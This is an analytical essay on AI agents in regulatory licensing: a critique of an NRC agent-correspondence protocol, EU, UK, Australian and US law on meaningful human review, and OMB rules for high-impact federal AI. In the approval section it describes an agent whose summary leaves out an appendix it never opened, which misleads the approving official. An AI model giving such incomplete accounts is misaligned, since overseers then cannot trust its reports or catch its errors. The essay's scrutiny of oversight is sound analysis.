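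Dave and colleagues' protocol won't accept a proprietary label without a justification, which mirrors only part of the affidavit rule. Software can check that an agent has filled in a justification, but under 10 CFR 2.390 an officer or senior manager has to vouch for it. The demonstration may have left this step out, as they say they omitted exception paths from their sequence diagram. But if an officer had to sign each proprietary answer, the exchange would take much longer than two minutes. The Commission could waive the affidavit for these answers, which would preserve the speed but give up the officer's check.

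The oath creates a similar problem. In the paper's design, the shared log is the docket, so an informal answer is on the docket as soon as the agent sends it. If NRC staff then rely on that answer in a safety evaluation, the NRC's 2001 notice would seem to require an oath. The first demonstration ends with "no further action" after an unsigned answer about detection performance, a fact that a safety evaluation might well use.

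According to the paper, staff must docket anything they rely on, through a formal request or a voluntary submission. So the applicant would have to send the important answers again in a sworn document. This could still save time, since both sides would already know what to put in it, but the two-minute exchange would often prepare for a formal step rather than replace it. Separating the log from the docket, or at least marking which entries staff may rely on, would also help.

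The answer about incomplete test reports shows what an applicant risks. The applicant's agent admitted to the NRC, in a permanent record, that the results lacked an independent quality review, and no official at the firm had to approve the admission first. The NRC benefited from hearing it promptly if it was true, and a manager with time to edit might have made it vaguer. But if the admission was false, the firm may have breached the accuracy rule through a message that none of its employees had read. The two-day reporting duty applies to information that the applicant has "identified", but the rule, which dates from 1987, doesn't address whether a finding by the firm's agent counts.

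Grounding and supervision are the protocol's main safeguards here. The firm's staff can watch the log and step in at any time, but a two-minute exchange leaves them little chance. The grounding requirement, as written, covers binding entries, and an informal answer isn't meant to be binding. A firm could add its own gate, since the protocol leaves each organisation free to arrange its internal work. Given the accuracy rule, a careful firm would probably hold any answer that concedes a defect or makes a new technical claim.

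The informal channel may also conflict with the NRC's policy on openness. Staff may hold a private call to clarify a draft request, but under the NRC's instruction the applicant can't use it to try out answers. Discussion of the technical substance belongs in a public meeting or public call. RCP leaves a far better record than a phone call, but according to the RCP paper, a complete log doesn't mean immediate public disclosure. If agents settled technical questions in a log the public can't yet read, they would be doing roughly what the NRC tells staff not to do in private calls.

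### What the approver sees

When a task reaches the gate, the agent requesting approval writes the summary for the human approver. In the valve case, the summary would leave out the appendix, as the draft request did.

Dave and colleagues reasonably answer that the reviewer can look beyond the summary. She can read the whole exchange in the log and see how the agent reached its conclusion in the NRC's internal records, a more complete trail than human reviewers usually leave. In the second demonstration, the agent searched regulatory documents five times, on subjects such as "software verification and validation", and the records show why it considered the lack of validation evidence the most serious gap.

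The citations in that trail can show that a regulation requires a source for the failure rate, but not that the application lacks one. Most formal requests depend on a claim that something is missing, and to check that claim, the reviewer has to know which parts of the application the agent did not read. The NRC's current checklist for branch chiefs includes confirming that the information isn't already on the docket, and the branch chief should normally also review the draft evaluation, including its gaps. An approver under RCP would likewise need at least the full draft, the passages it relies on and a list of the sections the agent skipped.

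### The corpus and the projected savings

To design the protocol, Dave and colleagues collected 1,236 documents from the NRC's public records on advanced reactors, including applications by NuScale, Holtec, X-energy and Kairos. They used a language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, to label each document by subject, type of interaction and any "blocking issue", but don't report how often people agreed with its labels. Responses to formal requests made up 69% of the documents, and 95% of all documents had no blocking issue.

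*AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) treats that 95% as the opportunity for automation and as part of the reason applications are slow and costly. It infers that a substantial share of formal requests are really clarification questions that agents could settle informally. But a blocking issue here means an outside dependency, such as waiting for NRC guidance or a supplier's data, so a question that takes engineers 120 hours of new analysis counts as unblocked if they have everything they need to begin.

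The authors' own cost model classes only 12% of formal requests as routine. Another 24% are "standard", a group that includes some clarifications over several rounds, so the most generous reading would make about a third of requests suitable for informal exchange. The paper's main scenario gives these costs for a review with 4,000 requests:

| Difficulty | Share of requests | Hours per request | Cost today | Cost with RCP |
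|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 12% | 2 | $0.2M | Under $0.1M |
| Standard | 24% | 12 | $2.9M | $0.5M |
| Complex | 57% | 120 | $68.4M | $19.6M |
| Novel | 7% | 240 | $17.5M | $8.0M |

The average request takes about 89 hours. At $250 an hour, 4,000 requests cost about $89 million, and the authors set this against a timeline of 42 months. For each level of difficulty, the model then removes the share of labour that AI is supposed to take over and adds a small amount for computing:

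cost with RCP = hours today × (1 − share automated) × $250 + computing

The main scenario assumes that AI does 72% of the labour on complex requests. The total falls to between $21 million and $44 million across the optimistic and pessimistic scenarios, and the review takes 15 months. These figures are model projections, not results from the pilot. The automated shares are the authors' own estimates, informed by studies of consultants, programmers and other office workers.

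Routine and standard requests together account for $3.1 million of the $89 million. Settling all of them informally, at no cost, would cut the total by less than 4%. Complex requests provide 80% of the projected saving.

The model also includes a more cautious alternative to RCP, in which each organisation uses AI internally but people still handle the formal exchange between them. This shortens the review to 21 months, at a cost of $54 million to $74 million. By these figures, 21 of the 27 months that RCP saves could be saved without agents corresponding with each other. The other six come mostly from assuming that each handover between the organisations takes 5 days with RCP, compared with 30 for novel requests without it. The timeline also depends on how quickly specialists can approve drafts.

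Dave's slides from May 2026 make the saving look larger by comparing $28 million and 15 months with $500 million and seven years. The $500 million is what NuScale paid for all 2 million hours of its certification work, but the model's baseline covers only the 356,000 or so hours spent on formal requests. Comparing the $28 million with the paper's $89 million is fairer and gives a saving of 68% instead of 94%.

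Even the 68% depends on AI doing most of the engineering behind complex requests. The second demonstration stopped before the applicant had to prepare a formal response, so the pilot provides no evidence of how much of that work agents could do or how many errors an official would have to catch before signing it.

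## When does the law treat a person's part in a decision as real?

A signature shows that an official approved a text, but not that she thought about it. Countries differ in how much more the law requires. Some tests depend on whether the official could have changed the outcome, and others on what she knew or whether she reached any conclusion at all. In the United States, the official who decides must consider the evidence, but courts rarely let anyone ask whether she did.

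Suppose a security guard applies to a public authority for a licence. The authority's AI agent drafts a refusal for failing to declare a conviction, which actually belongs to another man with the same name. The responsible official approves the draft after 20 seconds without opening the file. Whether the guard can rely on that 20-second review to challenge the refusal depends largely on where he lives.

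### The European Union: power to change the outcome

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Privacy Track's *Automated Individual Decision-Making* lists exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. The exception for decisions authorised by law matters most to public authorities, because a legislature can allow them to automate decisions if it also provides safeguards. Only human beings have the right, so it covers the guard but not a company that wants to build a reactor.

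European and British regulators have long said that an authority can't avoid Article 22 by placing an official at the end of the process if she merely rubber-stamps the output or applies it routinely, as Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) explains. They expect reviewers to weigh and interpret the system's recommendation, check it actively, and consider all the available input data, according to Mondaq's *ICO blogs on meaningfulness of human involvement in AI systems*. Under the European guidelines, the reviewer also needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The official in the guard's case had the authority but considered none of the data, so under this guidance the refusal was automated.

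The leading judgment on credit scores and automated decisions is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, from the EU's highest court, the CJEU. A lender had turned down a woman after receiving information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked the agency how it had scored her, it gave her the score and a general outline of the method but kept the weights of the factors secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

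The court held that producing the score was an automated decision because the lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that this relied on the German court's factual finding that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The court also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender made a decision, the agency would have no duty under Article 22 to explain its method, and the lender might not know enough to explain it. The judges sent the case back to the Wiesbaden court, which had to decide whether a German exemption allowed the scoring (Michalsons). According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the judges also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they don't invoke it.

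After SCHUFA, an authority can't rely only on its officials' formal power to disagree with an agent. If officials refuse nearly every applicant the agent flags, the flag may itself count as the decision. The judgment concerned a score that one organisation sent to another, but it is hard to see why the guard should have less protection just because the authority runs the agent itself.

A high rate of agreement is ambiguous evidence, though. If an agent flags 1,000 applicants and officials refuse 990 of them, the officials may be approving whatever they see, or the agent may be nearly always right. Suppose 50 of the flags later prove wrong, including those for the ten applicants the officials cleared. The officials then caught only a fifth of the mistakes. That fraction is much better evidence of the quality of their involvement than the 99% agreement rate, but somebody has to investigate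 the refused cases to calculate it.

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, mainly for suspending drivers automatically when its systems suspected fraud or customers gave low ratings. Persistently low ratings could end in permanent deactivation. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* adds that drivers lost their Uber income while their accounts were inactive, and that Uber has stopped the violations and appealed. "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human," the authority's deputy chair said, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). If the courts agree, notice with a right to undo won't be enough for a suspension, because if a regulator suspends the guard's licence on Monday and reviews the suspension on Wednesday,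 he has already lost two days' work.

### The United Kingdom: automation with safeguards

The UK had much the same rule until 5 February 2026, when Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR replaced it. Erskine-Fox writes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the change doesn't affect earlier decisions. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*).

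Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Article 22B restricts such decisions when they use especially sensitive data, such as health records. For any significant automated decision, Article 22C requires the authority to tell the person about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement. The law-enforcement rules in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), part of the Data Protection Act, use the same threshold, which could matter to a regulator that also prosecutes.

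The ICO's draft *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) proposes that a reviewer should assess a decision while she can still affect it, and have the discretion and authority to change it. She needs enough training to understand the system's logic and limits, and she should take the relevant data into account. These criteria apply to every decision about a person. Designing the system or entering its data doesn't count as human involvement in the decisions it later produces. In the draft's example, an automated clock flags an employee as repeatedly late. If a manager reviews the attendance data and then decides to issue a warning, that is a human decision, even though a machine collected all the evidence.

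The ICO lists granting or refusing a licence and issuing a penalty as decisions with legal effects. On its criteria, the refusal in the guard's case could count as a human decision only under a blocking gate, and even then a 20-second review without opening the file would not be enough. Under a veto window, the official has the authority and the chance to intervene before the refusal takes effect, but her silence doesn't show that she assessed it. Notice with a right to undo comes too late because it arrives after the refusal has taken effect. The ICO expressly rejects occasional spot checks, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement.

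Most messages in a regulatory case won't need this treatment. The ICO distinguishes a system that evaluates someone from one that applies a simple rule a person has already set, such as a shop's rule about which payment cards it takes. An automatic receipt for the guard's application is the second kind, and would have no significant effect anyway.

The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) explains that the guidance is a consultation draft of 31 March, that the previous version remains until the regulator finishes the new one, and that a statutory code will follow. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* points out that the insistence on human involvement being more than a token gesture predates the new law. Practice may lag behind, since the ICO's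 *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations apply the idea inconsistently.

Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026) explains that human review both determines whether a decision is solely automated and is something organisations must provide to comply with the law. An approval without meaningful review can therefore leave the guard worse off than open automation would. If the authority admitted that its agent had refused him, it would have to tell him so and let him ask for human intervention. If it records the refusal as the official's own decision, it will probably do neither. He still has a legal right to the Article 22C safeguards because her involvement wasn't meaningful, but he has to find out about the 20-second approval before he can use them.

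### What did the official know about the system?

The Article 22C safeguards do not apply when a person is meaningfully involved in a decision, even if AI strongly influenced the outcome. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that an older duty in English public law still applies. Public authorities must take reasonable steps to inform themselves before they decide, and Huq would extend this duty to information about the AI system.

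The duty comes from a dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. The council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools, but after an election the new councillors decided to keep them. That left little time to select pupils, and teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary thought the new plan unreasonable and ordered the council to carry out the old one. In 1976 the House of Lords, then the highest court, found his order unlawful. Lord Diplock asked whether the education secretary had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. He knew about the teachers' threat, but he hadn't established whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them.

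In the later *Plantagenet Alliance* case (2014), the court said that it is mainly for the authority to decide what to investigate and how far. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had the information it needed, a standard that lawyers call *Wednesbury*. It won't intervene merely because further inquiries would have been sensible. In *Balajigari* (2019), the Court of Appeal added that wider discretion makes it more important for the authority to have the relevant facts.

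Huq argues that an official who relies heavily on an agent needs to know whether it is suitable for the task and how reliable it is. In the guard's case, the official would want to know how the software matches names to criminal records and how often it picks the wrong person. An official who uses the same agent only to find documents, then reads them herself, would need to know less. For Huq, the extent of the inquiry depends on the statute and on how much the authority relies on the system.

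Huq reports that Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, thinks the duty should be more demanding when AI contributes significantly to a decision. Craig doubts that the *Wednesbury* standard is enough and suggests more searching review where AI threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq replies that the existing standard can adapt. If an authority relies substantially on an AI recommendation, facts about the system's reliability may become so central that deciding without them is irrational.

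The difference would matter in a middling case, such as one where the authority has the supplier's figure of 98% accuracy but hasn't tested the tool on its own records. The authority could argue that further tests were merely desirable, so omitting them wasn't a breach under *Plantagenet Alliance*. A court applying stricter review could decide for itself whether the supplier's figure was good enough. Courts are more likely to take Huq's route because it requires less change in the law. But the guard would struggle to win that way unless the authority knew almost nothing about its own tool.

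The duty may become heavier when more is at stake. *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) describes a recent case suggesting that the Home Secretary has a more onerous duty of inquiry in certain immigration detention decisions. Equality law provides another precedent. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police because the force had never tried to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. Officers checked each match before acting on it, but the court didn't accept this as a substitute for investigating bias, since people also misidentify others.

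Lawyers are already applying these ideas to particular uses of AI. Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* warns councils that they may struggle to defend a decision if they can't explain where its key inputs came from or how good they were. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) criticises the lack of any adequate assessment of how two tools affect the quality of asylum decisions. But no court in the cases described here has applied *Tameside* to an AI recommendation, and judgments on public-sector AI are scarce. According to Panopticon's *AI and Policing*, more than five years passed between *Bridges* and the next such judgment, *Thompson*. In a lecture, Sales (2025), a Supreme Court judge, explored ways in which judicial review is "not yet adequately suited" to scrutinising AI in government.

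### Australia: did anyone reach a conclusion?

Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest, and asked it to cancel the interest. Ian Celantano, the officer handling the request, discussed a payment plan with him by phone. Celantano then entered some details into a computer template for bulk letters and had the letter sent without reading it. According to the letter, the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 as a "payout figure" that included interest. Pintarich borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later told him that it had issued the letter in error and that he still owed interest.

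The Federal Court of Australia ruled against Pintarich by two judges to one in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). All three agreed that the letter, read naturally, meant his payment would clear the whole debt. But the majority held that a decision to cancel interest needs both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward expression of it. Celantano had thought about the payment date but hadn't reached a conclusion about the interest, and he wrongly believed he had no power to cancel so much. Because nobody had made the decision expressed in the letter, the tax office was free to decide the question afresh.

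The majority conceded that this might seem unfair and that people might be less able to rely on official letters. They thought such cases would be rare and that an agency would usually need evidence that a letter didn't reflect a real conclusion.

Justice Kerr dissented. He accepted that a decision generally involves a mental process, but said that this expectation "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". The majority had taken its two-part test from a migration case in which everyone agreed that the tribunal member had made up his mind and disputed only whether his decision was final. Kerr would have asked instead whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practices, and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. Celantano had authority over the request and deliberately produced the letter. In Kerr's view, he was no different from an official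 who dictates a letter, gets back the wrong text and signs it without reading it. Kerr thought an agency shouldn't be able to disown a decision because its officer meant something else. He also mentioned that the bank had lent Pintarich the money after seeing the letter.

Kerr is more convincing than the majority about how often this will happen. The majority was thinking of a clerk who chose an unsuitable template, but an AI agent can write a fresh letter for every case, and any of those letters could state a conclusion that no official has reached. The majority's view on the narrower legal question still stands. The High Court refused to hear an appeal, and the tax office reads the judgment as consistent with earlier authority, a position that Sladen Legal's *ATO Decision Impact Statement on Pintarich* calls troubling.

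An Australian official who reads an AI draft, agrees with it and signs it has made a decision, even if she wrote none of it. If she signs without reading it, someone could rely on *Pintarich* to argue that she made no decision. The guard might welcome that, since his application would still be open. But if the unread letter had granted his licence, the authority could use the same argument to take the licence away after he had started work. The case doesn't settle whether a general intention to adopt whatever the agent wrote would count as a mental process. The majority also described its test as a general statement that may not suit every issue.

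Some Australian statutes, including one on business names that Kerr cited, avoid the problem by treating a computer's decision as the agency's own. Broader reform is still on the way. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the Attorney-General is to lead the government's effort, and Carolino's *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care* (2026) includes a framework for automated decisions among the matters under consideration in July. On 7 September, Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a separate bill. According to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), it would bar agencies from automating discretionary judgments, with some exceptions, and require them to assess risks, explain automated decisions and keep people accountable. Cancelling a taxpayer's interest because it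 would be "fair and reasonable" looks like a discretionary judgment.

### The United States: a duty that courts seldom examine

The American rule came out of a long dispute over fees at the Kansas City stockyards. The Secretary of Agriculture had set maximum rates for the firms that sold livestock there, and the firms complained that he had done so without hearing or reading the evidence. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court said that if this was true, the order was invalid. Chief Justice Hughes wrote, "The one who decides must hear." Subordinates could take, sift and analyse the evidence, so the Secretary didn't have to sit through the testimony, but whoever made the decision had to consider the evidence first.

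When the case went back for trial, the Secretary testified that he had "dipped into" the bulky record from time to time "to get its drift", read the firms' briefs and the transcript of the oral argument at home, and discussed the proposed findings with officials. In 1938 the Supreme Court struck down the order because the firms had never had a fair chance to learn and answer the government's claims. It said the fault did not lie in how the Secretary had considered the case, and that it was not a court's job to probe his mental processes if he had given the hearing the law required.

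The parties returned in 1941 over a later order. By then the firms had questioned the Secretary at length about how he had studied the record and whom he had consulted. Justice Frankfurter wrote that this should never have happened, because nobody may cross-examine a judge about how he reached a judgment and administrators deserve the same respect. The first *Morgan* case therefore requires officials to consider the evidence, but the last one largely prevents anyone from questioning them about whether they did.

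In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Supreme Court held that a court may ask officials to explain a decision if the agency gave no formal findings when it decided. If the agency did give findings, the challenger must first make a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour. A quick decision alone is unlikely to meet that standard. In 1974 a federal appeals court refused to allow questioning of a new head of the FDA who had approved vitamin regulations within about two weeks of taking office, even though the hearing record ran to tens of thousands of pages.

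An American official who signs an AI draft can therefore point to a generous precedent. If assistants may sift and analyse the evidence for her, she can argue that software may too. The analogy is imperfect, because an assistant can tell her what he didn't have time to read, whereas the agent in the valve case didn't mention the unopened appendix. A challenger will usually do better to attack the reasons given for the decision. A court can set aside a decision that ignores important evidence in the record without establishing who overlooked it. If the guard's file contained a birth date that ruled him out, he could win without proving anything about the 20 seconds.

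American law is stricter about who makes the decision. Courts generally assume that an agency head may delegate work to subordinates but not to outsiders. In *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), a federal appeals court held that the Federal Communications Commission couldn't hand certain decisions about telephone competition to state commissions without permission from Congress. The court said an agency may take advice and information from outsiders but may not merely "rubber-stamp" their decisions.

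The Supreme Court took a relaxed view of what keeping control involves in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). A private company forecasts the costs of a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service, and the regulator uses those forecasts to set the charge on carriers. Under the regulator's rules, the forecasts are approved if it takes no action within 14 days. The Court upheld this veto window against a constitutional challenge because the company was subordinate to the regulator, which had the final say. Approving a licence refusal in the same way would fail the ICO's draft criteria. But the case concerned budget forecasts, and a court might expect more of an agency that refuses the guard a licence.

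It isn't clear that an AI system counts as an outsider. A tool that the agency runs and configures resembles office equipment, which has little to do with the law on delegation. The objection is stronger if a supplier chooses the thresholds, keeps its method secret and can change the model without telling anyone. The agency would then be approving judgments it can't examine, which comes close to what the appeals court meant by a rubber stamp. Executive-branch rules on high-impact AI add further duties.

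### Why hollow approval is hard to prove

The tests require different things of the same official:

| Test | Authority | Knowledge | Time | Actual thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22 GDPR, with guidance and SCHUFA | Real power to change the outcome | All relevant data | Review before the decision takes effect | An active check; strong reliance on a score points the other way |
| UK Article 22A, with draft ICO criteria | Discretion to change the outcome | The relevant data and the system's limits | Review before effect, in every case | An assessment of each decision |
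| *Tameside* | Taken for granted | The main issue: enough information to decide | No fixed rule | The right question |
| *Pintarich* | Necessary but not sufficient | Not a separate test | No fixed rule | The main issue: a conclusion |
| *Morgan* cases | The responsible official must decide | The evidence, which assistants may analyse | No fixed rule | Required, but courts seldom inquire |
| US limits on delegation | The main issue: the agency keeps the final say | Enough to avoid a rubber stamp | Silence can sometimes be approval | Seldom examined |

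None of them sets a minimum reading time. The 20 seconds are only evidence of whether the official thought about the decision, and the authority holds that evidence. In *Pintarich*, it was easy to show that the officer hadn't thought about the decision because the tax office wanted to show it, and the officer himself testified that he hadn't read the letter. The guard, however, needs to show that the official didn't think about the decision, while her employer has a strong incentive to say that she did.

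British law gives the guard some help, because a public authority has a duty of candour in judicial review and must explain to the court how it reached its decision. Cornerstone Barristers' *Decision making machines* (2026) suggests that authorities should also disclose their use of AI without being asked. An American court normally looks only at the record that was before the agency. A log of how long the official had the draft open might not be part of that record, and the guard would need strong grounds to ask for it.

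AI also makes written reasons weaker evidence that an official considered the case. Courts have long inferred thought from reasons, because an official who hadn't read the file would struggle to write good ones. An AI agent can produce a page of fluent reasons with citations for every refusal, including the wrong ones. In the United States, formal findings like these also make it harder to question the official under *Overton Park*. A copied error would be more revealing. If the refusal cites a document that doesn't exist, or gives the other man's birth date, the guard can argue that nobody who read the file would have signed it.

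Better records would make the inquiry less speculative. In its draft, the ICO asks organisations to record how the person was involved in the decision. A log of which documents the official opened, what she changed and how often she disagreed with the agent would show this far better than a signature, because she can give even the cryptographic signature in Dave and colleagues' protocol within seconds. The log would also be the guard's best evidence, so few authorities are likely to keep one unless they have to.

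## What oversight do governments require, and which decisions do they reserve for people?

The guard who lost his licence because of a name match can challenge the refusal only after it happens, and only if he learns how the official handled it. Governments also make rules that apply before a decision is made. Some impose duties related to the AI system, such as testing it and training the staff who operate it. Others reserve certain decisions for a person, however well the system performs.

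### What makes a US agency's AI "high-impact"?

The main US rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the White House. The memorandum, usually called M-25-21, covers independent regulators such as the NRC as well as ordinary departments.

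Its strictest duties apply only to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on certain interests. The protected interests include civil rights and privacy, access to employment, housing or credit, critical government services, health and safety, and critical infrastructure. An agency therefore has to judge how far the decision rests on the AI's output, and then how serious the decision is. The definition includes effects on any "individual or entity", so unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it covers the reactor company as well as the guard.

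A formal request about the unsourced valve failure rate that the agent found binds the applicant and concerns the safety of a reactor. The agent's output is probably a principal basis for the request if the reviewer issues it because the agent reported the missing source, but probably not if she noticed the problem herself and used the agent only to fetch the chapter. A patent refusal is harder to classify. It certainly has a legal effect, but the list of interests doesn't mention patents, and an agency would have to argue about whether a patent counts as access to a critical government service.

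The memorandum presumes that AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for decisions in any of 15 categories, including export controls, risk assessments of visa applicants, penalties in benefit programmes, and the design or testing of equipment that would be dangerous if it failed. An agency's review of a reactor design may or may not count as "design" or "testing", but the list isn't exhaustive, so a use outside it can still be high-impact under the general definition. If an agency decides that a use in one of the categories isn't high-impact, an official must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary of the reasons.

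Under M-25-21, a tool can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", so adding a reviewer doesn't by itself take it out of that category. Otherwise an agency could avoid testing an unreliable tool by having someone sign its output, and that person would have no test results showing how often the tool was wrong. But a footnote, which is the subject of most disputes about the memorandum, adds that AI can be part of a decision process in a category presumed to be high-impact without being high-impact itself, if its output isn't actually a principal basis for the decision.

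### What an agency must do with high-impact AI

Before deploying a high-impact tool, an agency must test it in a way that reflects the results it expects in real use. If the supplier keeps the code secret, the agency can send the tool queries and study the answers. The agency must also write an impact assessment covering the tool's purpose, data quality, costs, and possible effects on people's rights. Someone in the agency who had no part in developing the tool must review the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it.

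Once the tool is in use, the agency must also monitor how well it works, train its operators to interpret what it produces, and let users and the public comment where appropriate. People affected by an AI-enabled decision must be able to get a timely human review and to appeal, again "when appropriate". An agency that already has an appeals process can extend it to cover AI. For the guard, this review would come after the refusal, which is less than the British and European tests of involvement require.

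Vought also requires human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases", with a fail-safe where practicable, but doesn't specify when a person has to act. A blocking gate would presumably meet this requirement for almost any message, and a veto window might be enough for some. The memorandum leaves that choice to each agency.

Another footnote does describe one situation where it wouldn't be practicable for a person to approve each action in advance, which is when an AI safety mechanism has to act immediately to prevent harm. The agency must still decide who oversees the mechanism and who is accountable for it. Software that freezes an outgoing message because it contains another company's trade secrets seems to fit, since the message would be gone before anyone could approve the freeze. An automatic licence suspension fits much less well. It also acts immediately to prevent harm, but it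 causes harm if the system suspends the wrong person.

Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified them. The agency must still apply the practices where practicable and, where possible, let people who deal with the AI opt in or out. A trial in which the NRC's agent exchanged messages with one willing applicant could probably qualify. But the memorandum sets no maximum length or number of cases, and a formal request sent during a pilot would bind the applicant as much as one sent at any other time.

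The chief AI officer can also waive one or more of the practices for a particular system, but only after finding in writing that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer can't delegate this decision. A waiver must be recertified every year, and the agency must report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary.

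If a high-impact use doesn't meet the minimum practices and has no waiver, the agency must stop using it. This is a strong penalty, but only the executive branch can enforce it. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so the guard couldn't sue an agency for skipping the tests.

### Can careful review take a tool out of the category?

The most detailed official reading of "principal basis" concerns hiring. The memo *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) advises agencies on which uses of AI count as high-impact. Scott Kupor directs the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, and wants more AI in hiring. In a blog post accompanying the memo, OPM complained that agencies had been "overly cautious" and often treated any use of AI in hiring as high-impact. Much of the memo's reasoning also applies to licensing,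 because in both hiring and licensing an official checks a person's file against fixed criteria.

Kupor thinks AI output generally isn't a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and then adopts the result. He adds that oversight alone doesn't exempt the tool, because the official's own review must supply the justification for the decision. He calls the inquiry "functional, not formal", so an agency has to look at what officials do in practice. If they ratify the output without independently reviewing the record, the use is high-impact whatever the written procedure says.

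He asks for particular care with adverse recommendations. If an official's recorded reasons merely restate the AI's, and she hasn't checked them against the application, then the AI has supplied the justification. This is almost exactly what happened in the guard's refusal, since the official spent 20 seconds on it with the file closed and had no time to verify anything.

The valve request resembles another of Kupor's examples, in which AI checks a hiring file for missing documents before a final job offer. He considers this generally not high-impact when the AI only tells staff that something may be missing so they can follow up. But if a flag could remove a candidate, someone has to verify it against the source documents. A reviewer who applied the same standard to the valve would have searched the application for the failure rate before demanding it, and found the appendix.

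The difficulty with this reading is the time it requires. Kupor expects the official to consider the entire package, not just the AI's summary, and to be able to reach the same result from the source documents. Suppose a licensing office receives 1,000 applications a year, and each file takes 30 minutes to read but its summary takes three. Reading the summaries would take 50 hours a year, and reading the files would take 500. The AI can still save time by pointing to the relevant pages, but an office that counts on saving most of the 500 hours is relying on the summaries, and by Kupor's test it should treat the tool as high-impact.

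The agency also has to decide before deployment whether the tool is high-impact, although the answer depends on how officials will behave months later, when they are busy. Kupor partly addresses this with model text that commits agencies to revisit the decision if audits show that the review isn't working as documented. For résumé screening, he also wants enough sampling and quality assurance to support the official's reliance on the tool. These conditions are sensible, but they are close to the testing and monitoring that an agency avoids by calling the tool low-impact, so it is a little unclear what a conscientious agency would gain by doing so.

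FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, who welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to the treatment of tools that assess individual applicants. He pointed out that a tool can summarise a candidate and recommend a decision, yet still escape the minimum practices for high-impact AI. He said agencies had often reasoned that AI isn't high-impact if it doesn't directly make a decision.

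Kupor's memo supports that shortcut less than its summary suggests, because the appendix repeatedly discusses what officials do with the output. His interpretations are also not OMB's, although OPM consulted OMB, and M-25-21 prevails wherever it conflicts with the memo.

### What had agencies done by the deadline?

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the minimum practices in place or stop using the tools. FedScoop contacted 28 of them and reported the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

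Of the agencies that reported, the Department of Veterans Affairs had the most compliance work to do. It filled in all nine compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, some of which help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them. The Labor Department listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents, and said it had paused or discontinued any use that did not meet the requirements.

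Other agencies had done less than their statements implied. A NASA spokesperson said the agency's one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that monitoring was still in development and that nobody had completed the independent review. The State Department's two remaining high-impact uses had no information about appeals. The General Services Administration told FedScoop it hadn't needed to terminate anything for non-compliance, though its inventory didn't sort uses by risk.

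Some agencies reclassified AI tools as not high-impact, which freed the tools from the requirements. The Environmental Protection Agency did this with a records management system, and the Energy Department did it with two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Either change may have corrected an earlier mistake. An office assistant that drafts emails, for example, seems unlikely to be the principal basis for a serious decision. But outsiders can't tell whether an agency was correcting a mistake or avoiding the requirements without knowing its reasons.

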